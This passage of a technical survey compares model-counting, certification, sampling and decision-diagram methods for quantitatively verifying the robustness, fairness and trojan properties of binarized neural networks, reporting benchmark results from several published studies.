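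If each unit is stored whole rather than encoded as a sorting circuit, a robustness formula for ARCH4 would need roughly 600 variables, for the pixels, the unit outputs and the comparisons between classes. Sorting circuits add many thousands or millions of variables.

The difference is clearest when the solver has to prove that no solution exists, as it does at the end of every cell. Yang and colleagues gave each solver 500 seconds on each of the 125 robustness formulas that have no solutions. CaDiCaL, a leading solver that works on clauses, solved 77, and CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved all 125. These formulas had no XOR constraints, so the gain came from how CryptoMiniSat-BNN handles the network.

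### The 2025 comparison

Yang and colleagues compared ApproxMC-BNN, the counter built on this solver, with four others on 960 robustness formulas, using ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds and 4 GB of memory for each.

One of the four, ApproxMC-PB, is an earlier approximate counter that accepts pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over true-or-false variables. Two inequalities describe the three-input unit:

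- x1 + not x2 + x3 + 2(not x4) ≥ 2
- not x1 + x2 + not x3 + 2(x4) ≥ 2

When x4 is true, the second inequality always holds and the first requires two true literals. When x4 is false, the first always holds and the second requires two false literals. This encoding needs no auxiliary variables either.

| Counter | Type | Input | Formulas counted | Average time for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | exact | inequalities | 0 | – |
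| Ganak | exact | clauses | 424 | 1,505 s |
| ApproxMC | approximate | clauses | 770 | 774 s |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | inequalities | 816 | 284 s |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | whole units | 868 | 188 s |

The last column follows from the published scores, which are average times that charge 10,000 seconds for every unfinished formula. It understates the advantage of the faster counters, because their averages include harder formulas that the others never finished. (ApproxMC-BNN finishes 832 formulas when it also has to write certificates.)

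The figure of 960 matches the number of robustness formulas in the 2019 study, which Yang and colleagues cite as their source. The improvement is therefore in speed, and the networks are no larger than NPAQ's.

The comparison doesn't show that ApproxMC-BNN can count formulas that NPAQ couldn't. NPAQ left 26 of the 960 robustness formulas unfinished with 24 hours for each. ApproxMC-BNN left 92 unfinished, but it had only a seventeenth of the time. Yang and colleagues don't report how ApproxMC-BNN did on the 26 that NPAQ couldn't finish. Running it on those with the 24-hour limit would take at most 26 days on one core, or about a day on 26 cores, and would show whether the new representation makes more formulas countable or only speeds up counting.

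I expect it to count at least some of them, since it saves the most time in the proofs that end each cell. But a native representation doesn't remove the other causes of difficulty, because wide units still settle late and the parity constraints still cover half of the pixels.

### Networks trained for the solver

An engineer who hasn't yet trained the network can also change the training to make the resulting formula smaller and easier to solve, as Narodytska and colleagues did.

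Their main step was to set small weights to zero. BNN training keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign in the network. They replaced the sign with 0 whenever the real value was within about 0.03 or 0.04 of zero. A zero weight removes an input from the unit's constraint. For example, a unit with weights 1, −1 and 1 might become one with weights 1, 0 and 0, which copies its first input. They also trained some versions of the network with a penalty on weight size, which produced more zeros.

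The second step encouraged stable units during training. The program calculated a lower and an upper bound for each unit's sum over the allowed changes to the image, and the training objective rewarded units whose bounds had the same sign. This made about 40 per cent of the units stable on average.

The networks had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 units. The table shows the results on MNIST for changes of up to five brightness levels. The last column gives the share of counts that ApproxMC3 finished within ten minutes, among images known to have a violation.

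| Training | Test accuracy | Nonzero weights | Variables | Clauses | Counts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – | – |
| Zeroed weights | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 | 71% |
| Zeroed weights, stable units | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 | 70% |
| Zeroed weights, penalty | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| All three | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 | 95% |

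Zeroing the weights barely reduced accuracy on MNIST and raised it on the two harder image sets, from 82.1 to 84.1 per cent on Fashion and from 74.3 to 78.2 per cent on MNISTBG. Stable units made the yes-or-no search three to six times faster, but they didn't increase the share of MNIST counts that finished.

The ordinary network has no counts because its formulas were too large to build within 10 GB or too hard for the solver. This is partly due to the encoding. A sequential counter for a first-layer unit with 784 inputs and k near 392 needs about 307,000 auxiliary variables, and there are 500 such units. With 95 per cent of the weights at zero, the same unit has about 40 inputs and needs around 800 of them. NPAQ's sorting circuits, or a solver that stores each unit as a single constraint, would have been much less sensitive to width, so the failure to count the ordinary network doesn't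 show that zeroing weights is the only way to reach this size.

Narodytska and colleagues say their approach lets counting scale to larger networks, and they contrast their ten-minute time limit with NPAQ's 24 hours. Their networks have more hidden units than ARCH4 (1,100 against 400), but all have fewer nonzero weights. The counting problems also differ, because NPAQ lets any pixel flip, while Narodytska and colleagues let only pixels near their brightness threshold flip. The study is good evidence that an engineer can train a network of this size to be countable with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives an already trained network.

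Units in the same layer add up the same inputs, so an encoder could also share partial sums between them. For example, x1 − x2 + x3 and −x1 − x2 + x3 both contain −x2 + x3. In an ordinary BNN, the signs follow no pattern from one unit to the next, so there is little to share. Narodytska and colleagues suggest imposing a fixed pattern of zeros on the weights to create more overlap, but leave this to future research.

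### Why yes-or-no verification reaches further

Programs that check only whether a violation exists can handle larger networks than programs that count violations. According to Yang and colleagues, solvers that store each unit whole, such as MiniSatCS, scale to BNNs with thousands of units. MiniSatCS solved each of the 960 robustness formulas within 309 seconds, and CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved each within 75. But ApproxMC-BNN, which uses CryptoMiniSat-BNN as its solver, failed to count the solutions of 92 of these formulas within 5,000 seconds.

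Counting differs from yes-or-no solving in more than the number of solver calls. For the 835 formulas with solutions, a yes-or-no solver can stop at the first violation without proving anything. When a count needs hashing, the solver has to end every round by proving that it has found every solution in the cell, and it has to do so under parity constraints that each involve about half of the image's pixels.

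Verifiers for ordinary networks can handle even larger networks by calculating a range for each unit's output instead of searching through assignments. However, they don't count violations, and Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers.

The 2019, 2020 and 2025 studies all use fully connected networks, in which each unit can take input from every output of the previous layer. Convolutional networks, which are more common for images, might suit a solver better in one respect, because each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image and its constraint has only as many literals as the filter has weights. But the network applies each filter at many positions, and every position adds another unit to the formula.

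Yang and colleagues name large binarized vision and language models as a future target for their certified approach. Counting on such models would require scaling from about a thousand units to many millions, and the speed-ups so far are far too small for that.

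## Can a reported count be checked independently?

An outsider can now check most of the computation that turns a formula into a count, but not the earlier step that encodes the network as that formula. The first tools for this appeared in 2024, and a 2025 version works on networks of the size NPAQ handles. Before 2024, anyone who relied on a count had to trust ApproxMC and its SAT solver.

### Why a wrong count goes unnoticed

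Anyone can confirm a violating image from a SAT solver by running the network on it, but a count can't be checked this way. If a fault made the solver miss 30 per cent of the solutions in every cell, ApproxMC would report about 700 of 1,000 violations. This wouldn't look wrong, because a tolerance of 0.8 allows any estimate from 556 to 1,800, and a δ of 0.2 allows up to one run in five to fall outside that range. Counting again with new constraints wouldn't reveal the problem, because the fault would lower every estimate in the same way.

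Exact counters have a similar problem. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, point out that such a counter outputs only an integer, which doesn't reveal errors in its search. Mathematicians have published wrong counts too. In 1997, for example, Brendan McKay corrected a 1996 count of the closed knight's tours of a chessboard.

Comparing the answers of several counters helps a little. The competition organisers do this, but *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* warns against settling disagreements by majority vote, because counters that use the same technique may share a bug. It recommends having counters output proofs of their answers and fuzzing the counters, which means running them on many generated formulas.

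### One proof for the algorithm, one certificate for each run

Tan and colleagues split the problem into proving the algorithm's guarantee once and checking every run. Each run needs checking because a program can implement a sound algorithm incorrectly.

*Approximate Model Counting* (Tan and Yang, 2024) proves the guarantee with tolerance ε and confidence parameter δ in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. The proof includes the independence properties of random XOR constraints. It is in an open archive of Isabelle proofs, so anyone can run it through the proof assistant again.

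To make single runs checkable, a modified counter called ApproxMCCert writes a certificate. For each round, the certificate records how many XOR constraints the counter used and which solutions it found. A separate program, CertCheck, then tests the certificate. In the fairness count described earlier, a typical round stopped at 55 constraints, and CertCheck would have to confirm three things about it:

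1. Every listed solution satisfies the formula and the XOR constraints, and no two of them have the same input bits.
2. With 54 constraints there are at least 73 solutions, which is too many for a small cell.
3. With 55 constraints there are no solutions except the listed ones, of which there might be 40.

Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so the last two facts prove that 55 is the smallest number of constraints that gives a small cell. CertCheck can therefore skip the search that led to 55.

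Listing 73 solutions proves that a cell has at least 73, but proving that a cell has no more than 40 is harder. CertCheck combines the original formula with the 55 constraints and 40 clauses that each exclude one of the listed solutions. A SAT solver must then prove that this new formula has no solution, and another program, cake_xlrup, checks the proof. If the counter had missed a solution, the new formula would have one, so no valid proof could exist and the check would fail. With the default settings, a certificate needs nine such proofs, one for each round.

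When a formula has 72 solutions or fewer, the certificate lists them all, and one proof shows that there are no others.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, CertCheck confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 certificates (85 per cent). The project also revealed an infinite loop, besides the biased sampling and the fault in CryptoMiniSat's XOR handling mentioned earlier.

### Who supplies the random bits

Tan and colleagues describe a certified count as correct "modulo randomness". The random bits determine every XOR constraint, and therefore the number of constraints and the cell size in each round, and the final estimate. CertCheck establishes that the counter reported the estimate these bits determine. It cannot check whether the bits were random, so the proof assumes that they were.

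The random bits come from an outside source that the user has to trust. A 100-pixel image needs up to 99 constraints per round. Each constraint uses 100 bits to choose its pixels and one to choose its parity, so nine rounds use up to about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

The soundness theorem guarantees that if the random bits come from a trusted source, CertCheck accepts an estimate outside the tolerance with probability at most δ, however faulty the counter is. A counter may fail to produce a valid certificate, but it can't produce one for any estimate other than the one the bits determine.

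The theorem doesn't protect a buyer who lets the seller choose the bits. Suppose the seller wants a low count, and each run has a 10 per cent chance of giving an estimate below the tolerance. A seller who tries 20 sets of bits then has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one such estimate, and its certificate will pass. The buyer should therefore supply the bits, and only after the seller has committed to the network and the formula.

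Missing certificates also matter, because the theorem limits wrong accepted counts as a share of all runs, not just the accepted ones. If CertCheck accepted only a quarter of the runs, a δ of 0.2 would allow up to 80 per cent of the accepted counts to be wrong. For that to happen, runs with good estimates would have to fail more often than runs with bad ones, which is unlikely by accident but easy for a dishonest seller to arrange. A buyer can avoid the problem by treating every missing certificate as a failure.

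### Why clauses made the certificates too large

CertCheck handles CNF formulas, so in principle it could check NPAQ's counts as they stand, but in practice the certificates are too big. To confirm that an assignment satisfies a CNF formula, a checker needs a value for every variable in the clauses. The certificate must therefore record the values of all the auxiliary variables of the sorting circuits, even though they aren't part of the count.

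A certificate with nine rounds, each listing 73 solutions for the larger cell and about 40 for the smaller, contains roughly 1,000 solutions. For a formula the size of NPAQ's largest, with 3.5 million variables, that is about 3.5 billion values. If the formula keeps each unit whole, ARCH4 needs roughly 600 variables, and the certificate has about 600,000 values.

Yang and colleagues found that the extra variables increased memory use and running time as well as file size. They therefore certified formulas that keep each "at least k" condition whole, which their solver CryptoMiniSat-BNN accepts directly. The Isabelle proof needed few changes because Tan and colleagues had proved the guarantee for any kind of constraint on true-or-false variables. Yang and colleagues only had to define formulas with BNN units in Isabelle and apply the existing theorems to them.

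### Proof steps for whole units

Proving that no other solutions exist was harder. A standard SAT solver proof is a list of clauses, each of which must follow from earlier ones, ending with the empty clause, which can never be true. The standard formats have no step that derives a clause from a unit of the network, so MiniSatCS, the earlier solver that kept units whole, couldn't produce proofs. Yang and colleagues added such a step.

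The small example from the previous section has the clauses (x1 or not x2), (not x1 or x3) and (not x4), a unit whose output x4 is true exactly when at least two of x1, not x2 and x3 are true, and the condition that an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are true. The proof that it has no solution takes seven steps.

| Step | New clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not x1 or not x3 | the unit, with x4 false |
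| 2 | x2 or not x3 | the unit, with x4 false |
| 3 | not x3 | steps 1 and 2, with (x1 or not x2) |
| 4 | not x1 | step 3, with (not x1 or x3) |
| 5 | not x2 | step 4, with (x1 or not x2) |
| 6 | x1 or x2 or x3 | the parity condition |
| 7 | empty clause | steps 3 to 6 |

To check a step, the program assumes that the new clause is false and looks for a contradiction. For step 1, this means setting x1 and x3 to true. Two of the unit's three literals are then true, so x4 must be true, but (not x4) requires it to be false. This contradiction shows that the step is valid. Without the new kind of step, the solver would have to derive the same clause through the gates of a sorting circuit.

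The checker has to be fast because a proof may use many such steps. It stores each unit's literals as a row of bits, with one bit for each variable number from the unit's lowest to its highest. A unit's inputs usually have consecutive numbers, so a unit with 100 inputs takes about 100 bits, however many variables the formula has.

A translator, FRAT-xor-bnn, converts CryptoMiniSat-BNN's proofs into the form that the checker reads by filling in which earlier clauses each step depends on. Nobody has to trust either program, because a mistake in either can only lead to a proof that the checker rejects.

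The checker itself must be correct. Fichte and Szeider tested cpog-check, an unverified checker for certificates of exact counts, and it reported a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates. Changing one line of its source code fixed the error. Yang and colleagues' checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, has a formal proof, which they carried "down to machine code" with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. The checker's proof therefore applies to the instructions that the processor executes, so a compiler bug cannot undermine it.

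Writing proofs also limits which techniques the solver can use. Yang and colleagues switched off one that replaces one variable with another inside a unit, because their format has no step for it. They also stopped the solver from using units and parity constraints during one of its simplification phases. These restrictions may partly explain why the counter finished 36 fewer formulas when it had to write certificates, even though those runs had 16 GB of memory instead of 4 GB.

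### How many counts passed

Yang and colleagues ran the old and new pipelines on all 960 robustness formulas, with the same tolerance, confidence and time limit as in their comparison of counters. The two columns of times follow from their published scores, assuming that each formula a pipeline failed to certify counted as 20,000 seconds.

| Pipeline | Counted, with a certificate | Average time | Also passed the check | Average time for both |
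|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF clauses | 663 | 990 s | 41 | 2,600 s |
| Whole units | 832 | 130 s | 827 | 340 s |

The new pipeline certified 86 per cent of the formulas and the old one 4 per cent. The old pipeline failed mainly at the check, where only 6 per cent of its certificates passed within the limit, compared with 85 per cent in the 2024 experiments on CNF formulas. With whole units, all but five of the certificates passed. The other 128 uncertified formulas never reached the check because the counter ran out of time or memory.

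The averages imply that, over the certified formulas, checking took at least 1.7 times as long as counting. CertCheck-BNN has to run the solver again to produce the proofs that each cell is complete, and these calls are among the hardest in the count.

Yang and colleagues also report that the new pipeline is 218 times as fast as the old one. They calculated this only over the formulas that both pipelines certified, at most 41. The old pipeline averaged about 43 minutes per formula on the 41 it certified, so the new one probably needed only seconds for most of them. For the other 96 per cent of the formulas, the old pipeline's full running time is unknown because of the time limit, and the ratio could be larger or smaller. The number of formulas each pipeline certified is better evidence of the improvement than the speed-up.

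The results were similar for the simpler task of proving that a network has no violating input. The new tools certified 124 of the 125 formulas without solutions, and CaDiCaL with its checker certified 77. RoundingSat, a solver for linear inequalities, solved 123, but its checker verified only 67 of the proofs in time.

### A bug that testing missed

While building the pipeline, Yang and colleagues found a bug in the way CryptoMiniSat-BNN handled units, and fixed it. Take the unit from the example again. When its output x4 is false, fewer than two of the literals x1, not x2 and x3 are true. This is the same as

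not x1 + x2 + not x3 ≥ 2.

The solver rewrites the unit this way so that it always works with an "at least k" condition. The rewrite changes the sign of all three literals, so the solver must also update its record of which value makes each literal true. The faulty version didn't update this record and kept counting true literals by the old signs.

Suppose the solver now sets x1 to 0. That makes "not x1" true, so the condition needs only one of the other two literals to be true, which allows three of the four settings of x2 and x3. Using the old sign, the solver would treat "not x1" as false and conclude that both of the other literals had to be true. It would then set x2 to 1 and x3 to 0, losing the other two allowed settings. On a real network, an error like this could remove violating images from the count without any warning.

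Yang and colleagues say that the bug was hard to detect by conventional testing, and that they found it when they ran benchmarks through the certification pipeline. The example shows why a proof is effective at catching such bugs. To justify setting x2 to 1, the solver would have to add the clause (x1 or x2) to the proof. The checker would set x1 and x2 to 0, find that the unit still allows x3 to be 0, and reject the step.

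Certificates could also help explain the 19 overestimates in the comparison of NPAQ with the exact counter BDD4BNN. If CertCheck accepted the certificates for those formulas, that would rule out NPAQ's approximate counter as the cause, leaving NPAQ's encoding, BDD4BNN or a difference between the two specifications.

### What still has to be trusted

Yang and colleagues' tools start from a file that lists each unit's literals and its threshold k, and they don't check that this file matches the trained network. If an encoder rounds a threshold the wrong way or mishandles a negative batch normalisation scale, CertCheck will certify an accurate count for the wrong network. An analyst can catch many such mistakes by running the original network on random inputs and comparing its units' outputs with those in the formula. The solutions in the certificate are also useful test cases, because the original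 network should violate the requirement on each one, but these tests can't show whether the formula leaves out violations.

Fichte and Szeider show what a complete solution might look like. Their tool produces exact counts as theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The user also proves an "encoding lemma", which states that the formula's solutions correspond one to one with the objects being counted. For Latin squares, the encoder and the lemma took 983 lines. A lemma for BNNs would have to cover the arithmetic that turns batch normalisation constants into k, but an engineer could prove it once and reuse it for every network of the same type.

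A certificate can be valid even if the formula uses the wrong definition of a violation or the wrong distance limit, so someone has to read the formula and decide whether it expresses the requirement. This is easier when the distance limit is one line in a file instead of thousands of clauses.

An exact count with a certificate would avoid the assumption about the random source, but the tools aren't ready for BNNs. Ganak, the exact counter in the 2025 comparison, outputs only a number, without a certificate. Fichte and Szeider used a different counter, d4, which can output a circuit equivalent to the formula, and they turned the counts for 96 of 180 competition formulas into theorems. They didn't test BNNs. The largest competition certificate their checker handled was 33.9 GB, and it timed out on one of 126.9 GB.

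The Isabelle proof assumes that the separate checker for "no other solutions" is correct, and the proof of that checker relies on CakeML's model of the processor. The Isabelle proof also doesn't cover the code that reads the files, and it depends on Isabelle itself being sound. These risks are much smaller than those of using an unverified counter, but formal proofs can have gaps. For example, Fichte and Szeider found that a verified checker for exact counts depended on two unproved lemmas, and they supplied the proofs.

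## When do enumeration, sampling or decision diagrams do better?

A small BNN runs in microseconds, so an analyst can answer many of the questions in the NPAQ paper without a SAT solver, by running the network on every input or on a random sample.

### Running every input

NPAQ's robustness formulas cover fairly small regions. The table gives the number of images at each distance and how many of the 120 counts for the plain networks timed out. The last column estimates how long one processor core would take to run ARCH4, the largest network, on every image.

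| Flips in 100 pixels | Images | NPAQ timeouts (24 hours) | Estimated time to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 5,051 | 0 | 0.05 s |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1 | 1.6 s |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4 | 39 s |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 21 | 12.5 min |

These times are calculated, not measured. A 64-bit processor can compare 64 one-bit inputs with their weights in one instruction and count the matches in another. ARCH4's 51,000 weights fill about 1,000 groups of 64, so one image takes a few thousand instructions, or one to two microseconds on a 2.5 GHz core. The times in the table assume ten microseconds per image, to allow for less efficient code.

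NPAQ spent 26 days on the 26 robustness formulas it failed to count. Those formulas cover 1.6 billion images in total, which one core could check in about 4.4 hours. The same core could count all 960 robustness formulas exactly in roughly 26 hours. Even at 100 microseconds per image, the largest region would take about two hours. Checking every image is therefore feasible at the distances Baluta and colleagues studied, although their statement that the space of images at a given distance is "too large to check for misclassification one-by-one" is true of larger distances.

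Even with faster counters, enumeration still takes less time on the robustness benchmark. The average region has 9.9 million images, and checking them all at ten microseconds each takes 99 seconds. ApproxMC-BNN, the best counter in the 2025 comparison, averaged 188 seconds on the formulas it finished, which apparently come from the same benchmark, and most of its answers are estimates. The robustness formulas are a reasonable way to compare counters with one another, but they can be solved without one.

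Enumeration also runs the deployed program itself, so it avoids encoding errors. It can record which wrong label each misclassified image receives, or weight each image by its probability.

Enumeration time rises quickly with distance, though. Seven flips in 100 pixels give 16 billion images, which take nearly two days to test, and eight give 186 billion, which take three weeks. NPAQ's trojan formulas cover 2^96 images and its fairness formulas up to 2^66 codes. A million cores, each testing a million inputs a second, would need 2.3 years for 2^66 inputs and 2.5 billion years for 2^96.

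### Drawing inputs at random

The size of the space has no effect on the cost of random sampling, which depends on how common violations are. Suppose that a share p of the inputs are violations. The analyst runs the network on N random inputs and reports the fraction that violate the requirement. Chernoff bounds, which Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, also use, limit how far this fraction is likely to be from p. For the kind of guarantee that ApproxMC gives, they imply

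probability of an error ≤ exp(−Npε²/3) + exp(−Np(ε/(1+ε))²/2).

The first term covers estimates that are too high, and the second covers estimates that are too low. Both depend on Np, the expected number of violations in the sample. At ε = 0.8, their sum falls below 0.2 once Np reaches about 18. The analyst doesn't know p beforehand, but can keep drawing inputs until 18 violations appear.

| True share of violations | Runs needed at ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 | Runs needed at ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 |
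|---|---|---|
| 11% | 160 | 5,700 |
| 0.15% | 12,000 | 420,000 |
| 2^−40 | 20 trillion | 690 trillion |

When the proportion is 11 per cent, ARCH1's average within two flips, 160 runs take a couple of milliseconds. When it is 2^−40, the 20 trillion runs needed would take one core about six years, or a thousand cores just over two days.

Baluta and colleagues avoided sampling because rare events take many samples to measure, but violations were common in their own experiments. The smallest share in their trojan results is 0.15 per cent, so 12,000 random images with the trigger would have given the same guarantee as NPAQ for any of those counts. Most of the fairness shares are several per cent. The clearest exception is ARCH1's count of pairs in which "Divorced" raises the prediction. The paper rounds that share to 0.00 per cent, and estimating it would take at least 360,000 random pairs. NPAQ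 took more than 12 hours, or failed, on a sixth of the trojan and fairness formulas.

Hashing is therefore worth using when the space is too large to enumerate and violations are too rare to sample. For example, an engineer might edit a BNN with 100 input bits and want to know how often the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree on 2^60 inputs, the share is 2^−40. Enumeration is impossible and sampling would take years, which leaves hashing, though its solver may also struggle when disagreements are this rare. An analyst can sample for a few seconds first to find out whether violations are too rare for sampling to work.

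Sampling also can't prove that there are no violations, whereas a solver can. A million runs without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that the share of violating inputs is below about three in a million.

On the other hand, sampling works with any distribution that a program can draw from. In the earlier example of a scanner that flips pixels at random, the analyst could estimate the scanner's failure rate by simulating it, without weights or extra variables.

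### Testing against a threshold

Three of NPAQ's five authors co-wrote the 2020 paper, which presents a sampling tool called PROVERO. It answers a narrower question, whether the share of violations is below a threshold θ. The user chooses θ, a margin η and a confidence parameter δ. If the true share is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is above θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

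The obvious way to do this is to estimate the share to within η/2 and compare it with the threshold. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes over 55 million runs, whatever the true share is. Baluta, Chua and colleagues calculate that, at 70.9 milliseconds per run, this would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a 152-layer image classifier.

PROVERO saves most of these runs by starting with easier tests. Telling a share of at most θ1 from one above θ2 takes a number of runs that grows roughly with 1/(θ2 − θ1)², so a wide gap needs fewer runs. In the paper's example, the true share is 0.3, and PROVERO first tests 0.03 against 0.06. A low result would have proved that the share is below 0.1, but the result is high, so PROVERO moves to the other side of the threshold and tests 0.15 against 0.25. It finds that the share is above 0.25 and returns "no". According to the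 paper, a true share of 0.3 takes 4,246 runs, or about five minutes for the same classifier. If the share is very close to the threshold, the gaps have to shrink until PROVERO needs about as many runs as direct estimation.

PROVERO needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size and with any kind of unit, as long as they run quickly enough. Baluta, Chua and colleagues tested it on 38 networks with ordinary weights, including five classifiers of full-size photographs with 15 to 50 million hidden units each, whereas the largest network tested with NPAQ had 400.

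In return, PROVERO gives up the relative guarantee, so with η = 0.001 it can't measure very rare violations. It also returns only "yes" or "no", so an analyst who wants a number has to repeat the test with different thresholds.

How much this matters depends on what the share is for. One defence against adversarial examples, randomised smoothing, runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, so a few rare violations don't affect its answer. Baluta, Chua and colleagues also measured the largest change to an image at which PROVERO still certifies that violations are below one in a thousand. They report that this distance correlates strongly with the smallest change that leading attacks need to fool the network, although for one of the two attacks the correlation was 0.98 on one network and 0.39 on another.

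### Compiling the network into a diagram

A binary decision diagram is a compact flowchart for a true-or-false function. Each node tests one variable and has two outgoing arrows, one for each value. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at "true" or "false", and identical parts of the chart appear only once.

The toy network's first unit, x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, needs four nodes. Each one corresponds to a variable and the number of true inputs so far.

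| Node | Variable | True inputs so far | If the variable is 1 | If it is 0 | Solutions from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 0 | go to B | go to C | 4 |
| B | x2 | 1 | true | go to D | 3 |
| C | x2 | 0 | go to D | false | 1 |
| D | x3 | 1 | true | false | 1 |

To count solutions, a program works upwards from D, which has one solution. Node B has two solutions with x2 = 1, because x3 can then take either value, and one through D, which makes three. Node C has only the solution through D, so A has four in total. Counting takes one step per node, however many solutions there are.

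The decision diagram for "at least k of n" has k(n − k + 1) nodes plus two endpoints. A limit on flipped pixels has the same form, so 572 nodes, including the endpoints, can represent all 79 million images within five flips of a 100-pixel original.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe BNNQuanalyst, an extended version of their 2021 tool BDD4BNN. It compiles a BNN one layer at a time:

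1. Build a diagram of the input region.
2. Build a diagram for each unit in the first hidden layer and join them to the region, to get the relation between pixels and outputs.
3. Find which patterns of outputs the region can produce, and build the next layer's diagrams for those patterns only.
4. Join the two layers and eliminate the variables between them, which leaves a relation between the pixels and the second layer's outputs.
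5. Continue to the output layer, which gives one diagram per class.

The final diagram for each label contains exactly the images in the region that receive that label. The number of violations is the size of the region minus the number of images in it that receive the original image's label.

Step 3 makes the method practical. A region of 5,051 images can produce at most 5,051 of the 2^50 patterns of a 50-unit layer. For a network with ARCH2's shape and two flips, compilation took 0.42 seconds with this step and did not finish within the eight-hour limit without it. The method also needs access to the network's layers. When Zhang and colleagues tried to build diagrams from NPAQ's clauses instead, all 12 attempts timed out.

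An analyst can then reuse the diagrams for further questions, whereas each new ApproxMC count starts from the beginning. Counting the images with each wrong label takes one pass over the relevant diagram. For a smaller distance, the program intersects the diagrams with the smaller region, and for a larger one it compiles only the added images and merges the results. Zhang and colleagues used this method to search for the largest distance at which at most 0 or 3 per cent of the images were violations, and 73 of 80 searches finished. An analyst can also use the diagrams to find which pixels all the images with a given label have in common.

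### How the diagrams compare with NPAQ

Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on four networks and 30 digit images, allowing up to two, three or four flips. Three of the networks had the shapes of ARCH1, ARCH2 and ARCH3, and the fourth had 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 units. BNNQuanalyst finished all 360 counts within eight hours each, and NPAQ finished 294. The table gives average results for the network with ARCH1's shape.

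| Flips, up to | Images in the region | Nodes in the diagram | NPAQ | Diagrams, sequential | Diagrams, 39 parallel workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 2,115 | 317 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 | 166,751 | 42,545 | 1,143 s | 22 s | 2.4 s |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 625,142 | 4,090 s | 707 s | 38 s |

Each extra flip multiplies the running time of the sequential decision-diagram method by about 30 and NPAQ's by less than four. At five flips, the sequential method ran out of time on two of ten images and averaged 4.8 hours on the others. NPAQ would average about four hours at five flips if its time kept growing at the same rate, so decision diagrams seem to lose their advantage on one core at that point.

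All 294 of NPAQ's estimates in the 2023 paper were within 20 per cent of the exact count, far inside the tolerance of 0.8. In the 2021 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 26 of 115 estimates were outside that tolerance. The 2023 paper measures violations against the network's own label for the original image, as NPAQ does, instead of the correct digit. This would explain why the underestimates disappeared, but it doesn't obviously explain why the overestimates did. The newer comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that NPAQ's typical error on BNN robustness is small.

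Enumeration would still be hard to beat on this network. Running the network on all 4.1 million images within four flips would take about 41 seconds on one core, at ten microseconds per image. The decision diagram has one node for every six or seven images, so it saves little compared with listing the images.

The network with 784 inputs is a better case for diagrams. Enumerating the 15.7 billion images within four flips of an input would take one core about 44 hours, while the sequential version of BNNQuanalyst averaged 74 seconds on ten images. NPAQ failed on 27 of 30 images at four flips. It also failed on 14 of 30 at two flips, where the region has only 307,721 images and enumeration would take about three seconds.

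Decision diagrams grow too large when layers are wide. With a single hidden layer of 100 units instead of four layers of 50, the sequential version failed on six of ten images at four flips. At five flips, the parallel version finished two of ten and ran out of its 256 GB of memory on seven others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of units per layer is probably the main factor.

Decision diagrams struggle with large input regions even when the network is tiny. The largest BNN that BNNQuanalyst compiled over its whole input space had 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 units, and the diagrams had 153 million nodes. The tool failed on a network with 64 inputs and one hidden layer of ten units. NPAQ's trojan and fairness formulas, which have up to 96 free bits and much wider layers, are therefore far too large for it to compile.

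### Networks with more than one bit

Quantized networks, which use a few bits per number, also have finitely many inputs. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count violations in eight-bit networks. Their tool, VerQ2, splits the region according to whether each unit's output is at its minimum, at its maximum or in between. For each possible combination, it uses a solver to find the violating inputs one at a time and counts them.

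On 160 regions for networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements, VerQ2 gave an exact count for 119, usually in about a minute. Downing and colleagues estimate that enumeration would have taken over 22 hours for each. But 114 of those regions had no violations, so the comparison mainly measures how fast VerQ2 can prove there are none. In the other 41 regions, VerQ2 found only some of the violations in the time allowed, and a version of PROVERO, adapted to search for the share, gave a tighter upper bound on the network's robustness. This matches the arithmetic for BNNs, where solvers do better when violations are rare and sampling does better when they are common. In one region, VerQ2 found exactly 374 violations among almost three billion inputs. Sampling would need about 140 million runs to estimate that count at ε = 0.8.

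Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count violations in real-valued networks directly. They repeatedly halve the input region until each piece contains only violations or none, then add up the sizes of the violating pieces. They explain that binarizing the network and counting with NPAQ can't replace this, because violations generally don't carry over from either network to the other, a finding they credit to the 2021 paper on BDD4BNN. A count for a BNN is therefore not a reliable estimate for the real-valued network it was derived from.

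### Matching the method to the question

The table assumes about a day of computation on one core and, except in the row for PROVERO, a BNN that takes about ten microseconds to run.

| Method | Size of the input space | How rare violations can be | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | up to about 10^10 inputs | any, including none | exact |
| Random sampling | any | down to about one in 500 million | within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability 1 − δ |
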